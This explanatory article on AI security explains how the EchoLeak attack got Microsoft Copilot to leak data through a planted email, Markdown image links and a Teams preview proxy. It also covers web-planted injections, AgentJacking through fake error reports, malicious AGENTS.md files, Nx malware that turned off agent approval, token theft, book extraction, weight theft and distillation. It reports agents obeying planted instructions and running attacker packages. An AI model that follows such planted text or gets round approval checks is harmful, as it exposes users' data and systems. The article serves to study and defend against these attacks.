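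The attacker first needed Copilot to pick the email out of a full mailbox, and Copilot retrieves only material that seems relevant to the employee's question. Search systems of this sort commonly turn each passage into a list of numbers and choose the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. A short email would match only a few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one with many sections, each containing the same instructions under a different office heading, such as onboarding or leave of absence. Search systems usually cut long texts into pieces, so each section could match a question separately. The researchers had also considered scrambling some letters, which changes a passage's numbers but leaves it readable to a model. They couldn't fine-tune that method without knowing how Copilot's search worked, and the headings were enough.

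The email got past Microsoft's filter because it addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI or an assistant. Such wording is hard to catch without also blocking legitimate email, since office workers often ask each other to collect information.

Once the email was in the prompt, Copilot processed its instruction to take the most sensitive item from the surrounding material. Ravia uses the term "scope violation" for text from outside the organisation directing the model to data inside it, and considers this the main warning sign of the attack. Copilot broke no access rule, because it was allowed to read everything the employee could. The attacker could obtain whatever was in the prompt, including earlier messages in the chat and any documents Copilot had looked up.

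Copilot's answer then had to carry the data out. Microsoft filtered outside links from answers, but the filter caught only one way of writing them. In Markdown, the simple notation that chatbots use for formatting, a link's address can come directly after its text or be listed separately further down. The filter missed links written the second way, but the employee still had to click one for the attack to work. The researchers then used the same form for an image, which a browser loads without a click.

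The browser blocked the image because Copilot's page allowed images only from a list of approved addresses. So the researchers searched the list for a service that would fetch another address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation first. A preview service in Microsoft Teams didn't require an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams then requested the attacker's address, which contained the stolen text.

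Microsoft made the repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knew of no setting that a customer's administrator could have used to prevent the attack. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips separately listed links and embedded images from outside content, and the patches reportedly added ways to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's work. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found similar leaks from April 2023 onwards. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, mostly by blocking the route through which the data left.

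### What people plant on the web

Researchers developed EchoLeak. To find out what others were doing, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a monthly snapshot of two to three billion web pages. It published the results in April 2026. Google first looked for popular injection phrases, such as those telling a model to disregard its instructions. It then used its Gemini model to classify each passage by intent and by whether it looked out of place on the page, and people reviewed the classifications. Most of the phrase matches were harmless, because security researchers quote the same phrases in articles.

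Much of what remained was fairly harmless too. Some website owners planted pranks, such as an invisible request that assistants change their tone of voice. Others tried to add context to AI summaries, promote their business over competitors or keep agents away. One lured agents to a page of text that never finished loading. A few pages contained instructions for stealing data, mostly in crude ways. Several contained instructions to delete the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to work.

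Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more detections in the malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands. Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published by Forcepoint in the same week, presents similar material more alarmingly. It describes a page with step-by-step directions for paying $5,000 through PayPal, another with a command that would delete what looks like a backup folder, and one that asked for a secret access key. Sewani takes the reuse of wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling. Some of the ten cases look more like jokes or exercises. The page that asked for the key also told the model not to reveal "the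 flag", which players hunt for in hacking contests, and another page demanded a poem about corn. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) notes that neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a better example of criminal intent in *Fooling AI Agents*. A scam page for "military glasses" was meant to get past AI systems that review advertisements. Its author had hidden 24 injections on the page, using many methods so that one might work if the others failed. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working AI ad reviewer.

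In July 2026 the security company Zscaler reported a fake documentation page for programmers that told AI agents to pay a licence fee of a few dollars in cryptocurrency. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the sum the page requested. In Zscaler's sandbox, four of 26 models paid. Zscaler suspected that the attackers had kept the fee low to stay below agents' spending limits.

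Criminals have also begun to sell programs that put hidden instructions into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements for them on closed forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The calendar version is worrying because an invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it, and an assistant that summarises the day's meetings will read it. Other features may not work. Proofpoint doubted that an agent would process the text where one tool placed it in a PDF. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, notes that Proofpoint had not established that these techniques were widely used.

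Proofpoint suspects that criminals have been slow to switch to attacking AI systems because deceiving people still works so well. If so, the low number of serious attacks is poor evidence that AI systems can withstand them.

### What the scans miss

Common Crawl omits most social media, pages behind a login and sites that refuse automated visitors. It may also miss servers that no other page links to, as *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) explains. That study added 3,346 snapshots from Censys and a similar service, Shodan, to its sample of the October 2025 archive. No web archive contains the private email, shared documents or calendars that the office assistant reads.

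Searching for well-known phrases is also more likely to find crude attacks. The EchoLeak email contained none of those phrases, and Google's first filter would have discarded a web page written in the same style. Google therefore reports low sophistication partly because of how it searched.

Planted instructions can also come from the software that people install for their agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* covers a study by Ox Security of 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Ox found prompt injection and tool poisoning (planting instructions in a connector's description of its tools) in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious. The figure was 26% for flagged agent skills, which are packages of instructions that teach an agent a task. These are shares of the suspicious components, so they don't show how common the problem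 is overall.

Scans only count attempts, so a test named AgentJacking is better evidence that planted instructions work against real companies. @IT's *「エラーログをAIに解析させる」だけで感染 社内のAIを乗っ取る攻撃、対策は？* summarises the test from a July 2026 analysis by the security company Kaspersky. The researchers sent companies false error reports through Sentry, a service that collects errors from websites and apps. Each report contained an instruction to run a particular software package for "diagnosis". When developers had an AI agent look through the errors, the agent treated the instruction as legitimate and ran the package. This happened at more than 100 companies, some of them large. The package only contacted the researchers' server, but a criminal's package could have stolen passwords. Sentry blocked one pattern but declined to attempt a general fix.

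At least one real attacker has tried something close to this. In October 2026, TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reported that the firm Forever Security had found a file named AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents treat files with that name as project instructions. This one looked like engineering notes but contained instructions to install malware and send out login tokens. The researchers stopped the attack before it did much damage, and they suspect that a compromised website had dropped the file. In their tests, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both followed it. Agents are supposed to follow such files, so neither company has a bug to fix, and the practical advice is never to start an agent in the Downloads folder.

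### Training the model and marking the text

Developers can make a model less likely to obey planted text. Anthropic puts planted instructions into simulated web pages during training and rewards the model for recognising and refusing them. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and published reports, then generates variations on them and uses these to train Gemini and its filters.

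A developer can also mark untrusted text before the model reads it. Microsoft's method, Spotlighting, has three versions. The software can put a random marker before and after the text, insert a symbol between all the words, or convert the text into a simple code that the model can read. The developer uses the system prompt to tell the model not to obey marked text. The second and third versions should be harder to imitate, since the software also marks whatever the attacker has written.

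These measures lower an attacker's odds of success, but they still rely on the model to reject planted instructions. Training also works best against attacks that resemble known ones, and attackers can try new ones. In late 2025 Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for its browser assistant against an adaptive attacker, and still called this a meaningful risk. The risk grows with repeated attempts. If each email had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one email will probably resist a near copy. But an adaptive attacker will vary the emails, and can send many at little cost.

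### Filtering what comes in

A filter, usually a smaller model trained to recognise injections, checks outside text before the main model reads it. Microsoft sells one called Prompt Shields, and Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters its browser assistant's prompt.

Attackers evade filters by disguising the text or by making it look innocent. Unit 42 found pages where attackers had put invisible characters between letters, replaced Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, or split a command across several parts of the page. A simple filter doesn't flag the separate parts, but the model reads them together as a sentence. Other pages repeated the command in several languages, or assembled it in the browser after a delay, when a scanner might already have finished. The EchoLeak email needed no disguise because its text looked innocent. Ravia adds that good training data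 for filters is scarce because an injection can take almost any topic, tone or language.

Making the filter stricter means blocking more legitimate text. Sewani observes that security writers explain injections using the same phrases that are used to detect them. Unit 42's article, for example, opens with a notice asking AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes. The notice is itself an instruction to a model in a web page, and a filter would have to recognise it as harmless.

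David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword a command in endless ways, and advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Willison also distrusts filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. A filter still removes the crude attacks that make up most of what Google found, and its alerts can show the owner that somebody is attempting an attack.

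### Checking what goes out

Ordinary software can check what the model's output would do before it takes effect. It can refuse to load an image from an unknown address, or refuse to run tools in a risky order, such as reading a private file and then posting to a public site. Microsoft calls these defences deterministic, because such a rule blocks a given action every time, whatever the model has read, and calls training, marking and filters probabilistic. According to Gavish, Google can also change such rules through a settings file, which lets it respond to a new attack faster than it could by retraining a model.

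A rule blocks only what its author thought of. In EchoLeak, Microsoft's link rule covered only one of the two notations for links, and its list of approved addresses included a service that would fetch any other address. In 2026 Willison praised Anthropic's restrictions on Claude's web-fetching tool but reported that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had found a hole in them. Microsoft points out that planted text can also leak a single bit of information by having an agent either use a certain tool or leave it alone, if an attacker can observe whether the tool was used.

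Rules also work less well for actions that are sometimes legitimate. Kaspersky notes that running scripts, reading settings files that hold passwords and installing packages are normal on a programmer's computer, so security software that looks for odd behaviour has trouble telling a hijacked agent from one working normally. Failed actions may be a better signal. David C recommends logging them, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording of the planted instructions right.

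Under a stricter rule, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. The rule came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, and David C recommends it. The server would withdraw the office assistant's access to the client folders as soon as a stranger's email entered the conversation. The employee could still get a summary of the email, or of a client's file in a fresh conversation. But the assistant could no longer use the file to draft a reply to the stranger, and some employees will want it to. The rule also requires the server to know who really wrote the email.

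### Asking a person

The last defence is to have a person approve the action. Copilot can draft a message in Outlook, but the user has to send it, and the office assistant now works the same way. OpenAI introduced a warning that appears before ChatGPT opens an unverified address, and the code editor VS Code asks before it fetches an unknown one, according to @IT's *ChatGPTやClaudeが知らぬ間に操られる「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の脅威*.

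Requiring a user to approve actions can't help when the software doesn't treat the harmful step as an action. In EchoLeak, the employee asked a question and read the answer. The harmful step was displaying an image, and nobody would expect the software to ask permission for that.

Programmers also often switch approval off for coding agents to save time, Kaspersky found. Attackers can switch it off too. In August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software. After installation, a script looked for AI coding tools on the programmer's computer, started them with options that approve every action automatically, and told them to search for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The attack exposed thousands of secrets from hundreds of organisations, although some of the AI tools refused to carry out the search. The attacker's code was already running on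 the computer and instructed the agents directly, so this wasn't indirect injection. But it shows that an approval setting gives little protection if any program on the computer can change it.

People also approve things that look right. Few would question a three-dollar licence fee, or a draft confirming payment to an account number that the assistant took from a planted line in an invoice. The firm can improve its chances of catching such drafts by having the mail program, rather than the model, display each one as plain text with the recipient and every link address shown in full. For a change of bank details, the employee should phone the supplier on a number the firm already had.

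## Protecting the data and the model from theft

An attacker who can't trick the office assistant can still steal from the places where the firm and its suppliers keep their data. The targets are users' records (and the keys that open them), training text that the model has memorised, and the model itself. Each is stolen in a different way, so protecting one may not protect another. Attackers usually take records in bulk through a connector, but they get memorised text from the model's answers. A thief can copy the model as a file, and a rival can imitate it by collecting millions of its answers.

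### The Drift chatbot

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chatbot that firms put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift sends information from these conversations to the firm's customer database, which many firms keep at Salesforce. An administrator approves this connection once, through OAuth, and Salesforce issues Drift an access token, which works as a key to the database. Drift also gets a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. The connection keeps working without anyone entering a password again, so anyone who copies the tokens can use them too.

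Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce, Google Workspace and other services, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From 8 August to at least 18 August they used the tokens to copy data out of many companies' Salesforce accounts. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft announced a security issue on 20 August without mentioning the stolen tokens, and asked customers to reconnect Drift, which cancelled the old tokens. Google disclosed the theft on 26 August.

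Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, though fewer may have lost data. The theft also went beyond Salesforce. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that the attackers targeted tokens for Drift's other connections, including email, and that Google advised customers to treat all of those tokens as stolen too.

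The attackers used valid tokens, which Salesforce's software accepted, so they did not need a flaw in it. Excellent passwords and a second proof of identity for every employee would not have protected a customer, because the supplier held the tokens. The attackers then searched the stolen records for more passwords and cloud keys, which people often paste into support requests. The easiest way to prevent that part of the damage is to keep passwords and keys out of those requests.

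### Limiting a stolen token

Short-lived access tokens would not have been enough, because the attackers also had the refresh tokens. Refresh tokens also need to expire or work only once. If each works only once, a thief and the rightful owner will eventually both try to use the same one, and the service can then cancel the whole connection.

Thieves can also finish an attack before a stolen token expires. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, they used a stolen key to an AI service for roughly three weeks. A one-day expiry would have prevented most of the key's use in the second case, but it would not have interrupted the first attack.

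An OAuth scope is the list of things a token permits. A narrow scope limits the damage from a stolen token, even when the thief acts quickly. A website chatbot needs to add new contacts and perhaps look them up, but it doesn't need to export every support case. Suppliers often ask for broad scopes because that makes setup easier. A customer who can't change the requested scope can sometimes connect the product through a special account with access to only the necessary records.

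The customer can also restrict which network addresses a token works from. Okta, a company that sells login services, reported in September 2025 that attackers had tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account and failed because the account accepted connections only from approved addresses. This is one company's report of its own success, but the mechanism is simple and would have worked for other customers whose service offered the setting.

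Limits on outgoing data have to be placed where the data leaves. In the Drift theft, the data went straight from Salesforce to the attackers, so a victim's own firewall had nothing to block. A cap or an alarm on bulk exports at Salesforce would have been useful. The office assistant needs limits both on its own server and at the file service. The server should be able to contact only the mail service, the file service and the model's vendor. Suppose the firm has 40,000 client documents and the file service lets each key open 200 an hour. A thief with one key would get at most 200 documents before the key expired. Some broad questions from employees would also hit the cap, so the firm would need a way to raise it for a particular task.

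None of this protects a customer whose supplier loses control of its own servers. Anthropic reports that another ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider in 2026 and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The attackers, who used AI agents for nearly all the work, also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

A supplier may also send data somewhere the customer never agreed to. Anthropic says that in one instance Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. An engineer who thought he was using Kimi exposed internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. A firm can reduce this risk by keeping passwords out of prompts and choosing suppliers carefully, but it can't detect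 forwarding that happens on the supplier's side.

### Text that the model has memorised

Training adjusts a model's weights to make each next token in the training text more likely. If a passage appears often enough, the model may be able to reproduce it word for word. Researchers call this memorisation, and call it extraction when someone gets the model to output the passage.

The developer of a chatbot usually trains it to refuse such requests and may filter its answers. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether those safeguards work in *Extracting books from production language models*. From mid-August to mid-September 2025, they tried to extract books from four commercial models. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue exactly. If the model refused, they made random changes to the spelling and layout of the request and tried again, up to 10,000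 times. If the model produced an unbroken run of correct words covering at least 60% of the short passage they were looking for, they kept asking it to continue until it refused, it reached the end or they used up the allowed number of requests.

They scored the result by the share of the book that appeared in long, nearly exact stretches of the output. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, their best settings gave these results:

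| Model | Altered requests needed to get a continuation | Share of the book extracted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These are single runs with different settings for each model, so they can't be used to rank the models. GPT-4.1 began refusing requests at the end of the first chapter, so its low score mostly reflects those refusals and doesn't show that it had memorised little. Across the eleven copyrighted books in the study, most experiments extracted 10% or less, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of two copyrighted books and two older ones.

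All four models are now old, but the method still worked on some of the systems when the companies' 90-day notice period ended in December 2025.

It's less clear what this means for private data. Harry Potter probably appears in training data many times, in copies and quotations, whereas a client's contract might appear once or never. The attacker also needed the exact opening words. The experiment is good evidence that refusals and filters can fail to stop a model from reproducing memorised text, but weak evidence that a stranger could extract a record that appeared once in the training data. The danger is greater if a firm fine-tunes a model on its own files, because fine-tuning often uses the same small set of documents several times.

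Developers can reduce memorisation by removing repeated passages from the data before training. Katherine Lee and colleagues found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022) that models trained on such data produced memorised text about ten times less often. A stronger method, differential privacy, limits how much any one example can affect the weights during training and adds random noise to each update. Google used it for VaultGemma, a small model released in September 2025, and found no detectable memorisation in its tests. But VaultGemma performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, which is too weak for most products.

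After training, the developer can block answers that match long stretches of known text, though small changes in wording or punctuation may get past an exact-match filter. An alarm triggered by a hundred nearly identical requests could have caught the attacks on Claude and GPT-4.1 before either model produced a continuation. It would not have caught the first step of the attacks on Gemini and Grok, because both complied without altered requests.

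The firm with the office assistant can take the simpler option of keeping client records out of training. The assistant can look up a document when it needs one, and the file service can check whether the employee using it may read that document. Model weights have no such check, so if the firm trained one model on everybody's files, any employee who could use the model could try to extract any of them.

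### Copying the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can train it further to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer can't cancel the stolen copy the way it can cancel a stolen access token.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, mostly at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, sets out five security levels for weights. They identified 38 ways to steal weights (summarised in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*) and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. A system reaches a level if it can probably stop the attackers at that level.

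| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
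| SL5 | The same hackers on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Encrypting the stored file is necessary at the higher levels, but it is not enough, because a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run them. Some newer chips can keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip. More ordinary measures include keeping fewer copies, giving fewer people access to them, and making everyone use the weights through a narrow interface that has no command for downloading them.

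The large size of the weights file also makes it harder to steal. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes. If the data centre limited outgoing traffic from the servers holding the weights to 10 megabits a second, the copy would take more than nine days, and somebody might notice. The limit is practical because the model's ordinary answers are short pieces of text. It would not prevent the physical theft of a disk.

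It's hard to say which level the leading developers have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says this isn't public and offers only a personal estimate. In May 2025 Anthropic said that its new security standard didn't cover sophisticated state attackers or sophisticated insiders. On RAND's scale that falls short of SL4, and arguably of SL3, which includes insiders.

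Anthropic has since said more about its security, but without naming a RAND level. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights, fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and begun replacing other companies' software with its own. Replacing that software would remove some of the supplier risk that Cathedral exploited. It is harder to judge how much the 18,000 fixes helped, because outsiders don't know how serious the issues were or how many remain.

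*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check even the delay. The post still concludes that something changed, because the company described a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That is a fair reading, but the prospectus supports only the claim that Anthropic spent time on security, and a delay doesn't show which attackers the new protections would stop.

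SL5 is still a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 document that begins to set out the level's requirements for data centres, describes SL5 as protection that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable state hackers, whose expertise may be years ahead of public knowledge.

### Insiders

Employees can steal confidential files without hacking in, because they already have a password and a reason to open them. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Starting in 2022, Ding had uploaded confidential documents about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account over about a year. According to prosecutors, he copied text from company files into the notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Software that checked only for the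 original files leaving the company would have missed the PDFs.

Ding took designs and methods, which are harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that an employee can pass on some of it in a short conversation. The report lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposes a separate set of five security levels for it. Limiting engineers to the projects they work on reduces what one person can take. Requiring a second person to approve every export works well for weights, which few people ever need to move, but applying that rule to every document would make work impossible.

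### Learning from the answers

A rival who can't get a model's weights can query the model and train another one on the answers. In the original form of distillation, the student model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher model gives to every possible next word. A customer of a commercial model normally sees only the text it produces, so the student learns to predict that text instead. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that this current practice is closer to making synthetic data.

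The result is an imperfect imitation, and the rival needs a capable student model and the computers to train it. But the rival doesn't have to break into anything. A cap on outgoing traffic can't help, because the answers are the product the developer sells.

Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, are especially valuable for training a student model because they contain the intermediate steps as well as the result. Anthropic therefore shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning.

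In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and Claude's answer. In its September report, Anthropic accused seven developers.

| Developer | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
| --- | --- | --- |
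| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; accused of running a reseller through a shell company |
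| SenseTime | Not named | No count; accused of buying other users' transcripts |

The totals suggest fast growth, but they cover different periods. Anthropic had also become better at detection, so some of the increase may be activity it had previously missed.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that open accounts with false names and stolen cards. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Banning accounts one at a time achieved little. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba used, the traffic moved to a second pool.

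A single request may not look suspicious, so Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for the same narrow kinds of request across hundreds of accounts with shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It now tries to work out which organisation is behind a group of accounts before banning them together. It also uses classifiers to detect attempts to extract reasoning, and shares technical evidence with other AI companies.

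The distillers adapted as well. One ran more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, to find which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the distiller used the successful ones on a large scale. Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited a feature meant to protect the reasoning. With each answer, Claude returned a coded reference to its hidden reasoning, so that a customer's software could continue the conversation later. The two developers saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text.

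Anthropic responded with "preserved thinking", which stops customers from editing the earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that in November 2026 the company extended this to all accounts that use its programming interface. Anthropic warns that honest customers may have to adjust software that shortens old conversations or changes the available tools mid-conversation.

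Another countermeasure is to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and soon apologised, WinBuzzer (2026) reports. Researchers had objected that hidden changes could distort their tests of the model. Anthropic switched to openly sending suspicious requests to a weaker model, though a visible safeguard is easier to probe. Three months later, the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI jointly recommended subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. The researchers' objection applies to that advice too, because any detector will sometimes flag honest customers, who would then rely on deliberately damaged answers.

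### How much outsiders can check

Anthropic identified the developers from network addresses, payment records and details attached to requests, and says it traced some accounts to individual researchers. It hasn't published those records, so outsiders can't check how many exchanges there were or who sent them. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that Chinese progress is less independent than it looks, since some of it came from American models.

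Other sources offer some support. OpenAI and Google have reported distillation of their own models, and Anthropic says industry partners saw the same actors on their platforms in some cases. The joint US advisory names six Chinese companies, all of which except StepFun are also on Anthropic's September list. But these sources may not be independent. In her US Senate testimony, the AI policy researcher Toner (2026) cited disclosures by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the agencies behind the advisory may have relied partly on the same companies.

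Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). TechRadar reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations.

Large-scale distillation probably took place, since several competing companies describe it and one of them has explained the methods in detail. It is far less certain how much it improved the Chinese models. According to the summary in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in an April memo that such models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. To measure the effect, somebody would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers. Anthropic says it found significant gains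 in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gave no figures.

### What copying by questions costs

The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a rough idea of how many answers are needed. DeepSeek distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on problems from a hard American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1.

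A rival that wanted 800,000 examples from Claude Fable 5.2, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output, would pay about $166,000. Help Net Security gives the standard price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so each example would cost $0.008 for input and $0.20 for output. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, because the length of the answers is a guess and DeepSeek discarded many answers to get its 800,000. The estimate also leaves out the cost of training the student model. The students learned mainly to reason about problems with checkable answers, which is only part of what a leading model can do.

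Rate limits affect how long copying takes. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. The table shows how long it would take to collect 800,000 exchanges at that rate and under a stricter limit of 100 a day.

| Accounts | At 850 exchanges a day each | At 100 exchanges a day each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.6 years | 22 years |
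| 3,500 | 6 hours | 2.3 days |
| 20,000 | 1 hour | 10 hours |

The stricter limit would stop a lone copier but barely slow a large reseller. It would also annoy many honest programmers, whose agents can easily make more than 100 requests in a day. It would not change the $166,000 bill, although a distiller using stolen cards may not pay that anyway.

A different defence is to spoil the answers. Anthropic says that the techniques in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. If only one to ten of every hundred paid exchanges were usable, a distiller would pay between $1.7 million and $17 million for the same amount of usable data. If Anthropic instead blocked the other requests without charging for them, the distiller would lose time but little money.

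A per-account limit is much more effective if accounts are hard to open. With only 50 accounts at 100 exchanges a day, an attacker would need more than five months to collect the same number of exchanges. MiniMax's behaviour suggests that this delay would be a setback for an attacker. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic now requires some customers to prove their identity if it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans those who can't.

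## Checking that inputs and identities are genuine

An identity check like Anthropic's works only if the evidence is genuine, and a fraudster can show the camera a cloned face. Other automated systems check their inputs even less. A driverless car acts on its sensor readings, and many websites accept whatever name a visiting agent gives.

### Altered signs and road markings

Two demonstrations on Tesla-type driving systems made sensor spoofing famous. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that researchers at Tencent used small stickers on the road to steer a Tesla towards oncoming traffic. Researchers at McAfee put stickers on a speed limit sign and made a car speed up to 85 mph in a 35 mph zone. Both demonstrations are old and are weak evidence about the cars on sale today.

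*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) is a better guide. It tested three published methods of hiding a sign from four recent car models sold by popular US brands. The cars' software is secret, so the team designed the stickers on publicly available AI models and hoped they would also work on the cars. The team then drove at 5 mph towards STOP signs and 25 mph signs on a sunny car-park roof, starting about 50 metres away.

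Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and model used to design the attack, 28 never worked. The other two hid the STOP sign from one car in all three runs. The overall attack success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to unfamiliar models.

One likely reason is that three of the four cars remembered signs. The team showed a car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for a minute and drove past the spot, and the car still responded to it. An attacker hiding a sign from such a car has to fool it throughout the approach, while one showing it a fake sign needs to succeed only once. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car that fell for both attacks remembered signs and the car that didn't remember them resisted all six. The team tested only hidden signs on these cars, so the results don't show how well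 the cars resist fake ones.

Attackers can interfere with lane-keeping with stickers, shadows or false lanes projected from a drone or billboard, as *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes. Much of the recent evidence comes from simulators. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), for example, used one to test OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), researchers poisoned a lane detector's training data so that traffic cones would trigger errors. The cones then misled the detector in 57 of 100 images from a test on four closed roads, but still images can't show whether a moving car would have left its lane.

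### False satellite positions

A satellite receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The signals are very weak after travelling more than 20,000 kilometres, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. A jammer blocks the signals, while a spoofer sends imitations. In the "carry-off" method, the spoofer first matches the real signals, then slowly raises the power of its imitations until the receiver follows them instead. Nothing looks wrong because the receiver never loses its signal.

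Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, used a cheap radio transmitter to send false satellite positioning signals to commercial units that cars and roadside equipment use to tell each other where they are. The units accepted false journeys at 90, 145 and 200 km/h without detecting the attack. In simulation, the effective range was 91 to 547 metres, but about half of the simulated attacks still had a strong enough signal at 4.8 kilometres, so the true range is uncertain. This was a controlled test of communication equipment and doesn't show how a driverless car would react.

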